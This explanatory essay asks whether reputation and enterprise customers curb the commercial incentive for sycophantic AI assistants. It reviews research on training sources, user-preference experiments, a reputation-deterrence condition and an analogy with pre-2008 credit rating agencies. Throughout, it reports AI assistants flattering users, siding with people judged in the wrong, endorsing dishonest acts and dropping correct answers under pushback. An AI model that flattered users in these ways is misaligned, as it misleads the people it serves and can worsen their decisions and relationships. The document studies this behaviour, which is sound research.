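# Whether reputation and enterprise buyers restrain the market pressure toward flattering AI

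## Why flattery can pay, and why the market might correct it

AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude tend to agree with their users. Researchers use the term sycophancy for flattery of this kind, when an assistant agrees with, validates or praises a user more than the facts warrant. Flattery may help companies compete for users, because people may return more readily to a product that praises them. Commentators disagree about whether competition also restrains flattery.

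Suppose a café owner tells an assistant that business was good this summer, so all the owner's savings are going into a second café, and asks whether this is a smart move. A sycophantic assistant would reply, "Absolutely, you clearly have a gift for this." A candid assistant, meaning one that says what the evidence supports even when this contradicts the user, would reply that one good summer is weak evidence about winter trade and ask how many months of rent the savings could cover. If the owner instead asked whether sales rose in July, and the accounts showed that they did, the right answer would be "yes".

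*From Preference Data to Personalization*, by Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026), builds that last distinction into its measurements. It counts agreement as sycophantic only where the context calls for correction, qualification or resistance, so its grading system checks whether the user's claim is valid before evaluating the assistant's response. Counting every "yes" as flattery would exaggerate the problem.

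### Where the flattery comes from

Developers usually train an assistant in stages. In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next word in large amounts of text. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate curated examples of requests and good replies. In preference training, people compare replies, and the developer adjusts the model to produce more replies like the ones they pick; the best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Preference training is the usual explanation for sycophancy.

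Raters see two replies to the same message and choose the better one. A separate model, the reward model, learns from many such choices to score replies. The developer then trains the assistant to produce replies that score well. If raters tend to prefer replies that go along with a user's mistake, those replies score higher and the assistant produces more of them.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, calculate how much more common training can make sycophantic replies. In their idealised version of the training, the new probability of a reply is proportional to its old probability multiplied by e^(βr), where r is the reply's score and β measures how hard the developer pushes for high scores. Suppose, using made-up figures, that a model agrees with a false belief in 20% of its replies, and that raters prefer the agreeing reply to the correcting one in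 60 comparisons out of 100. At β = 1, that preference multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5, and agreement rises from 20% to about 27%. At β = 3, the odds are multiplied by 1.5 three times, and agreement reaches about 46%. So a fairly mild preference among raters can make the model agree much more often. The effect almost disappears where the model was already confident about the facts and hardly ever agreed with the mistake.

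Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreeing with a user's error over correcting it. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's own. For each question, they generated 64 replies that endorsed the error and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, agreement scored higher on average than correction. They then had a model write several replies to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from a larger batch made the selected reply more sycophantic on the questions where the scores favoured agreement, but more accurate on the others, which were the majority.

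That leaves open how much of an assistant's sycophancy comes from preference training. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested this on SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, three small models whose developers had released a saved copy after each training stage. They ran three sycophancy tests on every copy, which measured whether the model abandons a correct answer under pushback, echoes the user's opinions, and protects the user's self-image when giving advice. Before preference training, each model already showed at least 92% of the sycophancy it had afterwards. Preference training raised the score in only 4 of the 9 comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points in those four. On the advice test, Tülu 3's score rose from 47.5% after pre-training to 74.5% after supervised fine-tuning, then slipped to 73.7% after preference training.

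The training data are consistent with this. Yang and colleagues found a pattern of internal activity in each model that accompanies sycophantic answers, and measured how strongly each dataset evoked it. Per example, fine-tuning data and preference data evoked it about equally in two of the three models, and preference data did so somewhat more strongly in OLMo 3. But the models were trained on between 7 and 43 times as many fine-tuning examples as preference examples, and in every model the four highest-scoring datasets came from fine-tuning. Datasets about personas, full of words like "pleased" and "glad", tended to score high.

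Yang and colleagues acknowledge a gap in this evidence. Larger commercial models wrote much of the fine-tuning data, and those models had already been through preference training, so raters' tastes could have come in through their text. The three models are also far smaller than the leading commercial ones, whose training recipes are secret. "Secondary cause" is a fair reading for these three models, and it is reasonable to guess that the same is true of the rest.

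Bhattacharjee and colleagues reach a similar view by looking at the human choices themselves. People preferred the more agreeable reply more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points in one well-known dataset, 8.6 in another and 1.5 in a third. The gap was often largest where agreement was warranted. Two decisions that developers control also raised sycophancy. When an AI judge graded a small model's replies during training, instructions that stressed values such as supportiveness and empathy produced 2.95 percentage points more inappropriate agreement than instructions that played those values down. Across 14 models, placing a profile of the user directly before the question added 6.97 points.

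Whether customers can discourage flattery depends on where it comes from. If it came mainly from an unavoidable human liking for agreement, every developer that trained on human approval would get it as a by-product, whatever its customers wanted. If it comes mainly from the choice of fine-tuning data, grading instructions and personalisation features, a developer can change it, and customers who dislike it can give the developer a reason to. Even the rating stage involves choices. For example, the dataset with the 1.5-point difference drew its raters from five countries and was designed to capture diverse values. But a developer with this control can also increase flattery, and Yang and colleagues remark that developers tend to benefit when sycophantic models keep users engaged, while users bear most of the risk. The next question is therefore what a developer earns from each choice.

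### The case for the market, and the case against

The argument that the market corrects flattery by itself consists of three claims, and any one of them could be true while the others are false.

*Accuracy-sensitive buyers reward candour.* An accuracy-sensitive buyer is a customer who loses money or standing when an answer is wrong, and so has a reason to pay for the truth. In *Lies, Damned Lies and AI Sycophancy* (2026), the economist Zorina Khan writes that high-stakes users in finance, medicine and science are already developing non-sycophantic systems at premium prices, that a trade in auditing and certifying AI is growing alongside them, and that private enterprise is likely to do better than regulation. Khan gives no prices or sales figures. Some developers talk as though such buyers shape their business. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said at Davos in January 2026 that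 the company does not "need to monetize a billion free users", according to Sources' *Davos kicks off the AI turf war*. PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO* reports his view that enterprises care less about viral features than about reliable systems. These are a seller's remarks about its own strategy, and Chris Lehane, policy chief at its rival OpenAI, dismissed the focus on enterprise as "elitist". An enterprise buyer, meaning an organisation that buys AI for its staff or its own products, may also care more about cost or speed than candour.

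*Scandals deter flattery.* Most users never test an assistant for flattery, but they read the news. On this view, one widely reported episode informs them as well as many private checks would, as when OpenAI withdrew an overly agreeable update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025. But embarrassment creates market pressure only if customers leave or the developer believes they will.

*Developers protect their reputational capital.* Reputational capital is the future profit a firm expects because customers trust it, and which it would lose if they found it unreliable. A developer that values this asset will limit flattery before any scandal because it anticipates that loss. OpenAI made a version of this argument in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), saying that people whom ChatGPT genuinely helps will "decide to subscribe for the long haul". In *Moving beyond one-size-fits-all*, OpenAI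 executive Fidji Simo similarly wrote that a central question in customising the product is how to favour long-term value over short-term satisfaction.

The opposing claim is that consumers like being flattered, so a developer that holds back loses them to one that doesn't. Rozado, in *The Age of AI Flattery*, compares the situation to social media and warns that as competition intensifies, developers may feel compelled to put engagement and market share ahead of accuracy. In a 2025 brief for Georgetown Law, three former US consumer-protection officials similarly argue that measures to reduce sycophancy may conflict with how a firm makes money, so firms are unlikely to adopt them unprompted. These arguments assume that users want flattery, and Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, report experimental evidence against that assumption.

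Both sides could be right about different customers. Khan describes segmentation, in which companies supply candid AI to one group and warm AI to another, and counts it as a market response. Perhaps it is, but a bank's purchase of the candid version does not help a casual user who gets the flattering one.

### When reputation is enough

Around 1980, economists worked out how reputation can keep sellers of ordinary goods honest. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, imagined a world without courts, where the only penalty for selling shoddy goods as good ones is the loss of future customers. A firm stays honest if the profit it would lose on future sales, discounted to the present, is greater than the one-time gain from cheating. A firm that sells at cost has no future profit to lose, so it always cheats, even if every buyer hears about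 it at once. Good quality therefore has to sell at a premium large enough to make honesty more profitable than cheating.

Klein and Leffler assumed that all buyers learn of the cheating by the next period. Shapiro (1980), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, asked what happens when they don't. If a firm could save 100 per period by cutting quality and the interest rate is 5% per period, a premium of 5 per period is enough to keep quality up when buyers notice after one period. If they need three periods, the premium has to be nearly 16. If they can notice after one period but overlook the true quality nine times out of ten, it has to be 50. Shapiro gives product safety as an example of a feature that buyers can miss even after purchase.

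A simplified condition carries this over to AI. Reputation deters flattery when

g < p × δ^d × L

Here g is the extra profit the developer makes now by flattering, and L is the profit it loses later if users find out. The chance that someone notices the error and blames the developer is p, the delay before that happens is d, in years, and δ is the yearly discount factor, the present value of one unit of profit a year away. Together, p and d make up error visibility. A user who follows bad advice may never learn that it was bad, or may learn it and blame bad luck, and either possibility lowers p.

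The rival claims can be restated using these terms. Buyers who care about accuracy reduce g and may make it negative, because flattery loses sales immediately. Scandals raise p and shorten d. Reputational capital is L, which includes future profit, so a developer that loses money today can still have a large L. Those who think the market rewards flattery believe that g is large, and many would add that L is small because users who enjoy the flattery will stay even after they learn about it.

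A developer can also see g much sooner than L. In an A/B test, a company gives randomly chosen users a new version and compares their behaviour with everyone else's. A rise in use can show up quickly in such a test, while lost trust may take years to appear. It is unclear whether developers have measured flattery this way. Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy* (2025) lists this among the questions companies ought to answer.

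The following cases illustrate how the condition behaves, using hypothetical values of g = 10, L = 100 and δ = 0.8. Only error visibility changes from case to case.

| Case | p | d (years) | p × δ^d × L | Compared with g = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty code | 0.9 | 0 | 90 | Candour pays |
| Bad personal advice | 0.05 | 1 | 4 | Flattery pays |
| Inflated bond rating | 0.8 | 3 | about 41 | Candour pays |

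Faulty code fails when someone runs it, and the programmer knows which assistant wrote it. Bad personal advice is harder to notice and trace to its source. The café owner who opens a second shop never learns how the year would have gone without it, and has little reason to question a reply that was pleasant to read. With a delay of one year, candour would be profitable only if p rose above one in eight. A scandal could raise p that far if it led people to connect many private disappointments with one product.

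With the numbers in the bond rating row, delay alone cannot explain why the rating agencies failed before the financial crisis of 2008. A rating is a published opinion on how likely a borrower is to repay, and it can take years to prove wrong. In this example, a three-year delay cuts the expected penalty by about half, but the penalty is still four times the gain. The delay would have to exceed nine years before inflating the rating became profitable. So either the gain from a generous rating was much larger than in the example, or the agencies had much less to lose from being wrong, or investors who lost money were less likely to blame them than the assumed p of 0.8.

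## Experiments on whether users prefer flattering assistants

A developer gains from flattery only if users like it, so g, the extra profit from flattering, depends partly on users' tastes. Several research groups have tried to measure this by giving people more and less flattering assistants and asking which they preferred. The results seem to conflict at first. Most groups found a clear preference for the flattering version, while Conlon and Schwardmann found a slight preference against it.

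The groups compared different things, though. A developer's product already flatters users to some extent, and the developer can add or remove flattery. Users could be indifferent to extra praise but still miss the usual amount, so adding flattery might not attract customers even if removing it would drive some away. It therefore matters whether each experiment's assistants were more or less flattering than the baseline assistant, meaning a commercial model as it behaves by default.

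### How much the default already flatters

Batista and Griffiths, in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), suggest a quick way to see chatbots' default tendency to agree with users. A user can ask a chatbot whether films are getting longer or it only seems that way, then ask the same about films getting shorter. The chatbot will probably agree both times.

The best-known measurement of how often AI models approve of users' actions comes from *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, which Cheng, Lee and colleagues published in *Science* in March 2026. They sent 11,587 requests for advice and descriptions of questionable behaviour to 11 models, including ones from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Among replies that took a side on what the user had done or planned to do, the models approved 49% more often than humans did.

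Some of that approval was probably deserved, since many of the requests were ordinary questions about what to do. The approval is harder to excuse in two other sets of prompts. Cheng and colleagues took 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly, choosing only posts where the community had ruled against the writer. The models sided with the writer in 51% of them. In another 6,560 statements, people described things like lying about when they had sent a document or forging a supervisor's signature, and the models endorsed 47%. The Reddit result held when the researchers replaced the forum's judgments, which reflect its own norms, with those of paid raters.

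Conlon and Schwardmann measured flattery in a different setting, mostly decisions about money. They listed 201 arguments for or against various choices and checked which ones a chatbot mentioned after the user said which way they were leaning. When the chatbot had instructions meant to imitate a product like ChatGPT, 62% of the arguments it raised supported the user's leaning.

To see whether that was typical, the researchers sent the same 60 opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies. Every model gave more supporting than opposing arguments. The chatbot in the experiment was more sycophantic than about 65% of them. The earliest models flattered somewhat less than later ones, but from 2024 onwards there was only a small upward trend, which could easily be chance (p = 0.136). If the trend were real and continued, models would take about ten years to become as sycophantic as the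 version the researchers had deliberately made worse.

This flat trend is good evidence against a rapid race towards more flattery, at least in first replies to questions of this kind. It is much weaker evidence that reputation holds developers back, because the trend would also be flat if developers had already found the amount of flattery that users like best. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that today's models may be close to that "bliss point".

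### Whether users want more

For the experiment behind that suggestion, the researchers recruited 1,510 American adults in March 2026 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each person made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how much of $3 to send to a stranger, how to invest a sum of money, or what tax a household owes. Most of the decisions affected what the participants earned. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then either decided alone or talked to a chatbot for up to four minutes.

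The chatbot had only its ordinary instructions in half of the chats. In the other half, it also had a one-sentence instruction to help people feel confident in their leaning and their reasons for it. The added sentence raised the share of supporting arguments from 62% to 77%. Participants knew that conversational style might vary, but not that the chatbots differed in this way.

After each chat, the researchers asked whether the participant wanted a future conversation to be with the same chatbot or a different one. For a randomly chosen 1% of participants, they acted on one of these answers. If the answer was "same", the person's last chat used the same model and instructions, and if it was "different", both changed. Economists call this an incentivised choice, because the answer can affect the person who gives it. Someone who chooses a dull chatbot out of politeness risks having to talk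 to it again. The incentive here was tiny, a 1% chance of affecting one short conversation, but the choice is still somewhat closer to behaviour than a rating is.

People wanted the same chatbot again about 65% of the time. The figure was 1.5 percentage points lower for the more sycophantic version. They also rated that version 0.07 points less useful on a five-point scale and 0.03 points less enjoyable.

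These differences are very small, and the one in repeat choice falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. Given the margin of error, the true effect of extra flattery could plausibly be anywhere from a three-point penalty to zero. The results therefore don't establish that users reject more flattery, but they almost rule out a real preference for more, which a flattery race would require.

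Half of the chats ran on GPT-4o and half on the newer GPT-5.2, and participants chose GPT-5.2 again 5.6 points more often, nearly four times the effect of the extra flattery. They also asked for the chatbot's help more often on decisions with a correct answer than on other decisions, and less often on moral ones. They seem to have mostly wanted to get the task right.

On questions with a correct answer, people who had talked to the default chatbot made smaller errors than people who had decided alone. The chatbot also moved people's decisions away from their first leanings, so those who leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together. Of 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% had expected the gap to widen. With the more sycophantic chatbot, the gap was about the same as with no chatbot. Customers therefore have little reason to punish a developer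 for the default amount of flattery in tasks like these, because the advice still leaves them better off.

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) also found no preference for more flattery. They gave one model, GPT-5.4-mini, four personas. The baseline had no special instructions. They instructed the "soft-sycophantic" persona to affirm the user first and raise doubts gently, and the "hard-sycophantic" persona to agree even when it had reason to think the user was wrong. They instructed the "objective" persona to judge claims on their merits and change its position only for a good reason.

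Naveed and Fain first checked that the personas behaved differently. They asked each one factual questions, then had a simulated user keep insisting on a wrong answer. Afterward, the objective persona was right 81.9% of the time, the baseline 59.6%, the soft-sycophantic persona 44.7% and the hard-sycophantic one 8.7%. On a general knowledge test without any pressure, all four scored between 53% and 54.4%. So the instructions changed how readily the model gave way without affecting its knowledge.

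Then 200 people each discussed three policy questions with one of the personas, such as whether a four-day working week should be standard. On five-point scales, the two sycophantic personas were rated no better than the baseline for respect, satisfaction or trust. After adjustment, the hard-sycophantic persona scored about 0.03 points higher than the baseline on respect and 0.12 points lower on satisfaction. With roughly 50 people per persona, the study could have missed a difference of a quarter of a point, so it is weak evidence on its own, but its results agree with those of a far larger experiment on a different kind of task.

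### Whether users would accept less

The same 200 people did rate the objective persona lower than the baseline, with averages of 3.76 against 4.41 for satisfaction and 3.73 against 4.26 for trust. It also scored 0.7 to 0.8 points lower on respect than each of the other three, even though it was instructed to be respectful. People came away less confident in their opinion after 14% of discussions with it, compared with 4% for the baseline. This loss of confidence might explain why they were less satisfied, but it might also be a result of useful discussion.

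Naveed and Fain do not conclude that people prefer a less accurate assistant, because their participants never saw the accuracy scores and were discussing matters of opinion, where the objective persona could not be proved right. Participants faced its disagreement without seeing any benefit from it. Candid feedback also had no visible benefit in a second study, in which 198 people revised complaint emails using a persona's feedback. All four groups improved their drafts, and the final emails were about equally good across personas, perhaps because the emails were too easy for candid feedback to make a difference.

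Cheng and colleagues tested whether people resist less flattering replies about more personal matters, in three experiments with 2,405 people. In the first two, with 804 and 801 people, participants imagined themselves as someone whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong in a quarrel. They then read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, 800 people spent eight rounds of messages discussing a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot whose replies were either approving or disapproving.

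People rated the approving replies 9–15% higher for quality. They trusted the approving chatbot's competence 6–8% more and its integrity 6–9% more, and rated themselves about 13% more likely to return to it with similar questions. These percentages are differences in average ratings on a seven-point scale, so the last one does not mean that 13% more people would return. In the live chats, the approving chatbot also raised people's belief that they were in the right in the quarrel by 25% and lowered their willingness to apologise or make amends by 10%.

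The approving chatbot in the live chats endorsed users about as often as leading commercial products do. The experiment compared this chatbot with one that disapproved of users, so it provides little evidence about demand for more flattery than people get today.

A disapproving assistant was roughly a fair stand-in for a candid one in the imagined quarrels, where its reply matched what most outsiders thought. It was a worse stand-in in the live chats, because nobody had judged those conflicts and some participants must have been in the right, so a candid assistant would sometimes have taken their side. But unfair criticism can't fully explain why participants preferred approval, because the preference was at least as strong in the imagined quarrels, where the criticism was deserved. The researchers had no neutral version to compare. They found that people often took a neutral reply as quiet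 approval.

If people object to the manner of criticism more than to the criticism itself, a developer could keep the users of a candid assistant by making it warm. Cheng and colleagues tested this in their first experiment by writing each reply in both a warm, human style and a flat, machine-like one. Style had no detectable effect on quality ratings or willingness to return, and Cinoo Lee, one of the researchers, told reporters that tone "made no difference", according to an Associated Press story on ScienceAlert. However, the approving reply's lead in trust in the adviser's integrity was smaller when both replies were warm. Naveed and Fain can't separate the effects of manner and criticism in their own data, because the objective persona's instructions also told it to be brief and skip unnecessary praise.

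### Who gets the trust

In these experiments flattery increased participants' ratings of trust, at least at first. This is a problem for the argument from reputational capital, which assumes that flattery puts customers' trust at risk. Participants in the *Science* experiments often described the approving chatbot as "objective", "fair" or "honest" when it had only repeated their own view.

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes three experiments in which 3,285 people talked to chatbots about four political topics. According to Tech Policy Press' *What Research Says About AI Sycophancy*, participants stated their view on an issue such as gun control, then talked to a chatbot that validated it, one that challenged it, or one with no special instructions. People preferred the validating chatbot to the disagreeable one and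 chose it more often. They also failed to notice the validating chatbot's bias, seeing it as unbiased and the disagreeable one as highly biased.

They were half right, because a chatbot told to oppose whatever the user believes is biased, but so is one told to support it. Rathje and colleagues found that the validating chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme by presenting one side of the facts, while people enjoyed it because of the validation. A user who can't tell that an answer is slanted has no reason to think less of the company that supplied it. So in the condition for reputation to work, p is low however much the user cares about accuracy.

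### Do the results fit together?

In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 people briefly discuss a personal situation with three unlabelled assistants that had the same instructions on tone. One affirmed their views, one stayed neutral and one challenged them. When asked which they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6% picked the affirming assistant, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Those who picked it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. People who picked the challenging assistant more often said that its advice was the most objective.

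The table sets out what each group compared.

| Study | Less flattering version | More flattering version | What people favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Similar to default | Extra flattery | Less flattering, by 1.5 points in repeat choice |
| Naveed and Fain | Default | Two levels of extra flattery | No clear difference |
| Naveed and Fain | Objective | Default | Default, by 0.64 points out of 5 on satisfaction |
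| Cheng and colleagues | Disapproving | Similar to default in the live chats | More flattering, by about 13% on willingness to return |
| Rathje and colleagues | Disagreeable | Validating | More flattering |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Neutral or challenging | Affirming | More flattering, chosen by 54.6% |

A simple explanation for all six rows would be that users are content with roughly the flattery they get now, don't want more, and rate an assistant lower for giving less. Approval would rise between a candid assistant and the default one, then level off. Naveed and Fain provide the best single test because they tested personas both more and less flattering than the default on people from the same pool, and the participants' ratings follow this pattern. Conlon and Schwardmann's result fits the leveling off, and Cheng and colleagues' result fits the rise.

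The conclusion about giving less flattery is less certain than it looks in the table. Most of the unflattering assistants were harsher than a candid one would be, because they disapproved, disagreed or challenged by design. Only the objective persona was instructed to judge each claim on its merits. Nobody tested a tactful reply to the café owner, one that acknowledged the good summer and then asked about the winter rent. Users might happily accept such a reply.

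Another explanation is that the subject of the conversation matters more than the starting point. Conlon and Schwardmann mostly asked people about money, where bad advice could lose them some, and found no preference for flattery. Cheng and colleagues and Ibrahim and colleagues asked about people's own lives and found a considerable preference for it. People may want reassurance when they discuss their marriage but information when they ask about their taxes. Conlon and Schwardmann note that flattery may have stronger effects where someone's identity or ego is at stake. The policy discussions are some evidence against this explanation, because people care about their opinions and extra flattery still didn't make the assistant more appealing. None of these groups compared default and extra flattery in conversations about personal conflicts, which would decide the matter. Ibrahim and colleagues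 came closest, but they had no default assistant, so it is unclear whether their affirming assistant flattered more than ordinary products do.

If the simple account is right, the fear that developers lose out competitively by showing restraint is partly justified. A developer that made its assistant noticeably more candid than its rivals' would probably see its ratings fall. But it would gain little or nothing by making the assistant more flattering, so there is no obvious reason for flattery to keep rising from its current level. If the rival explanation is right, that limit may not apply to products that people use mainly for companionship or personal advice.

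### From ratings to subscriptions

All of these experiments measure how much an assistant appeals to people soon after they have used it. The results help estimate g but provide almost no information about L, the later loss if users find out, because people gave their ratings before most advice could go wrong. For example, someone told that a quarrel was not their fault might later lose the friend, but they would already have rated the assistant.

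Most sessions were also very short. Conlon and Schwardmann's chats lasted about three minutes, and Naveed and Fain's policy discussions averaged 3.4 exchanges. Users might tire of praise after a month, or grow attached to it. The only evidence from a longer period comes from another study by Ibrahim and colleagues, which split 1,364 people between the three kinds of assistant and a group with none. Those with an assistant had 12 conversations over three weeks, on topics where uncritical support could do harm. They showed no sign of tiring of praise. People felt better understood by the affirming assistant than by the neutral one from the start, and the difference grew.

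By the end of the experiment, people with the affirming assistant were a little less satisfied with their dealings with other people than those with the neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale). Reputation does little to prevent this kind of harm, because someone who finds their friends slightly less satisfying than before is unlikely to blame a chatbot, especially one that seems understanding.

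About 16% of the people with an assistant failed to finish all the sessions, and the share did not differ significantly between the three versions. This is weak evidence that candour doesn't drive users away, because participants earned a $10 bonus for completing every session and so had a reason to stay with an assistant they disliked. Subscribers, by contrast, save money by leaving. No one in any of the experiments was asked to pay for an assistant, and it is hard to guess how many cancellations, if any, a half-point drop in satisfaction would cause.

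The personas are also artificial, because researchers made them by adding instructions to an existing model. A developer can train a model to be candid over many thousands of examples, which might make its candor more tactful. Nearly all the participants were Americans writing in English.

Users outside the laboratory have behaved differently from the participants in these experiments at least once. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants, who didn't know which model they were using, preferred GPT-5.2 to GPT-4o. Yet when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, enough users demanded the older, warmer model that the company brought it back. These users had been talking to GPT-4o for months and knew which model they had lost. Developers can observe such attachment directly, and they can also run A/B tests on real users, as OpenAI did before it released the April 2025 update to GPT-4o.

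## Credit rating agencies: a reputation argument that failed

Credit rating agencies sell opinions on whether borrowers will repay their debts. Before the 2008 financial crisis, they defended themselves by arguing that a firm that depends on its reputation for accuracy would lose too much by pleasing its customers with inaccurate opinions. Some people now make the same argument on behalf of AI developers. The agencies nonetheless gave their top grade to thousands of mortgage securities that they soon had to downgrade. Economists and lawyers have proposed several explanations, and some apply to AI developers much better than others.

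### What a rating is and who pays for it

Companies and governments can borrow by issuing bonds, which are loans that investors can buy and sell. A rating agency publishes a letter grade for each bond it rates. On the scale that Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch use, AAA is the highest grade, grades down to BBB- count as "investment grade", and anything lower is "junk". AAA investments have historically had an expected loss rate below 0.05%, compared with under 1% for BBB, according to an April 2010 statement from the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee. *Credit Rating Agencies and the "Worldwide Credit Crisis"* (Hunt, 2009) reports that just before the credit crisis peaked, S&P, Fitch and Moody's had issued 98% of outstanding ratings from agencies that US regulators recognised.

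John Moody began publishing ratings of railroad bonds in 1909, and for about sixty years investors paid for ratings by subscription. In the early 1970s the agencies switched to the issuer-pays model, in which the company selling a bond pays to have it rated. *Credit Rating Industry* (Jeon and Lovo, 2013), a survey of research on the agencies, attributes the switch partly to fast photocopiers, which had made it easy for investors to read the ratings without subscribing. A typical fee is 0.04–0.05% of the amount borrowed, or $80,000 to $100,000 on a $200 million bond.

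An issuer wants a high grade, because investors then accept a lower interest rate. It pays the agency one fee for a preliminary assessment and another if it wants the agency to publish the result. An issuer that dislikes the likely grade can keep it private and try another agency. So an agency earns more from grades that issuers like.

The agencies replied that their reputations were worth more to them than any fee. In a 2002 statement to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, S&P said the continuing value of its ratings business counteracted any short-run temptation to inflate ratings (Lo 2012, *Reputation and Competition among Information Intermediaries*). Hunt calls this theory of reputational capital the dominant view of ratings among legal scholars and policymakers. It was plausible because Moody's, for example, had revenue of $2.26 billion in 2007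 and would have been foolish to risk that for a fee of $100,000.

### What happened to the top-rated mortgage securities

The ratings that failed were mostly for structured finance. A bank would pool thousands of mortgages and sell investors claims on the homeowners' payments, divided into layers called tranches. When homeowners defaulted, the junior tranches took the losses first, and the senior ones lost money only after the layers below them had lost everything. This let a bank turn a pool of risky loans into many securities that looked safe, as long as too many loans didn't fail together. Collateralised debt obligations (CDOs) repeated the process using tranches of other securities. According to Jeon and Lovo, roughly 60% of structured products were rated AAA, compared with less than 1% of corporate bonds.

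These ratings depended heavily on assumptions about house prices. Fitch's model in 2007 assumed that prices would keep rising, and it stopped working if they fell by 2%. From 2000 to 2007, Moody's rated $4.7 trillion of mortgage securities and $736 billion of CDOs, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *Credit Ratings and the Financial Crisis* (2010), a staff report from the official US inquiry. Mortgage defaults began to rise sharply in 2006. In its final conclusions, the commission reported that 83% of the mortgage securities Moody's rated AAA that year were eventually downgraded.

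Many of the downgrades were drastic. In *The Credit Rating Crisis*, Benmelech and Dlugosz (2010) counted more than 11,000 downgrades of AAA securities. In November 2007 alone, agencies cut 500 tranches by more than ten notches, enough to take even an AAA security to junk.

Investors eventually punished the agencies. On 21 May 2008, Moody's said it was investigating errors that might have led it to wrongly give some structured products AAA ratings. Its share price fell 15% that day, wiping out $1.7 billion of market value (Löffler 2011, *Can Market Discipline Work in the Case of Rating Agencies*). The loss was more than twice its profit for all of 2007, so Moody's clearly had a valuable reputation to lose. But investors reacted only after Moody's had collected years of fees.

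The fall in May 2008 also followed Moody's own disclosure of an investigation, and an agency that expects such a reaction has a reason to keep quiet about its mistakes. That year, SEC staff found that a committee at one agency knew a faulty model had produced the agency's ratings for almost a dozen securities, but left the ratings in place for several months. The committee considered the agency's reputational interest in not making the error public.

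Löffler warns against concluding from one crisis that reputation can't work. Between 1981 and 2006, an average of 0.02% of investment-grade structured products defaulted each year. The rate jumped to 1.03% in 2008. These ratings had never been through a crisis before, so investors had had little chance to find out which agencies were careless. This is a fair point about investors, but it also means the agencies could sell many ratings before anyone could check them.

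### A model of when reputation fails

*Rating the raters* (Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet, 2009) examines whether the agencies' defence holds even in theory. Lo restates its model for a single agency.

In each period, a new company wants investors to fund a project, which is either good or bad. The agency can tell which, but investors can't. The agency publishes a good or a bad rating. If the rating is bad, nobody funds the project and the agency gets no fee.

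An agency is either honest, and always reports what it sees, or opportunistic, and gives whichever rating earns it the most money in the long run. Investors don't know which type an agency is. Its reputation, q, is the probability that they assign to its being honest.

Investors revise q as they learn more. If a project with a good rating turns out to be bad, they know the agency lied. Its reputation drops to zero, and it never earns another fee. If the project turns out to be good, q stays the same, because both types of agency would have given it a good rating. A bad rating raises q, since an opportunistic agency might have lied to get the fee.

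When a bad project arrives, the opportunistic agency therefore has to choose between a fee now and all its future fees. Suppose that investors trust its ratings completely and a good rating earns a fee of F. If a share λ of projects is good, an agency that always tells the truth earns λF per period on average. If one unit of profit in the next period is worth δ today, all its future fees are worth δλF/(1 − δ) today. The agency never lies if this is at least as large as F, which means that

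δλ/(1 − δ) ≥ 1

The fee F cancels out, because a larger fee makes both lying and staying in business more profitable. Whether the agency lies depends on how many projects are good and how soon investors discover the truth. If half of the projects are good, δ has to be at least two-thirds for the agency to stay honest. Suppose a dollar received a year from now is worth 80 cents today. If investors discover lies after a year, δ is 0.8 and the agency stays honest. If they need three years, a period lasts three years, so δ is about 0.51 and the agency lies at least some of the time.

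The model's assumptions favour the agencies' defence, since they include that every lie comes to light after one period and that a single lie destroys the business. The agencies also compared losing all their future business with gaining one fee, but an agency that chose a stricter method for rating mortgage securities stood to lose fees on a whole class of products.

If the condition fails, an agency with a better reputation lies more often. The table shows this with made-up figures, assuming that half of the projects are good and δ is 0.6. The fee depends on how much a good rating raises investors' confidence in a project, and reaches 100 if they trust the rating completely.

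| Reputation (q) | Fee for a good rating | Chance that an opportunistic agency lies about a bad project |
|---|---|---|
| 42% | 54 | 52% |
| 60% | 63 | 57% |
| 78% | 73 | 70% |
| 92% | 86 | 100% |

Each truthful bad rating means turning down a fee, but it improves the agency's reputation and moves it down one row. As its reputation improves, its good ratings are worth more to issuers, so it can charge more for a false one. The loss from being caught also grows, but it stops growing once a truthful bad rating would convince investors that the agency is certainly honest, because its reputation can't improve beyond that. In this example, the agency can lose at most about 86 in today's value. Above a reputation of 92%, the fee exceeds that loss, so an opportunistic agency always lies.

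Investors can reasonably trust such an agency. If they are 95% sure that it is honest, a good rating is still strong evidence that a project is good, even though an opportunistic agency would give every project a good rating.

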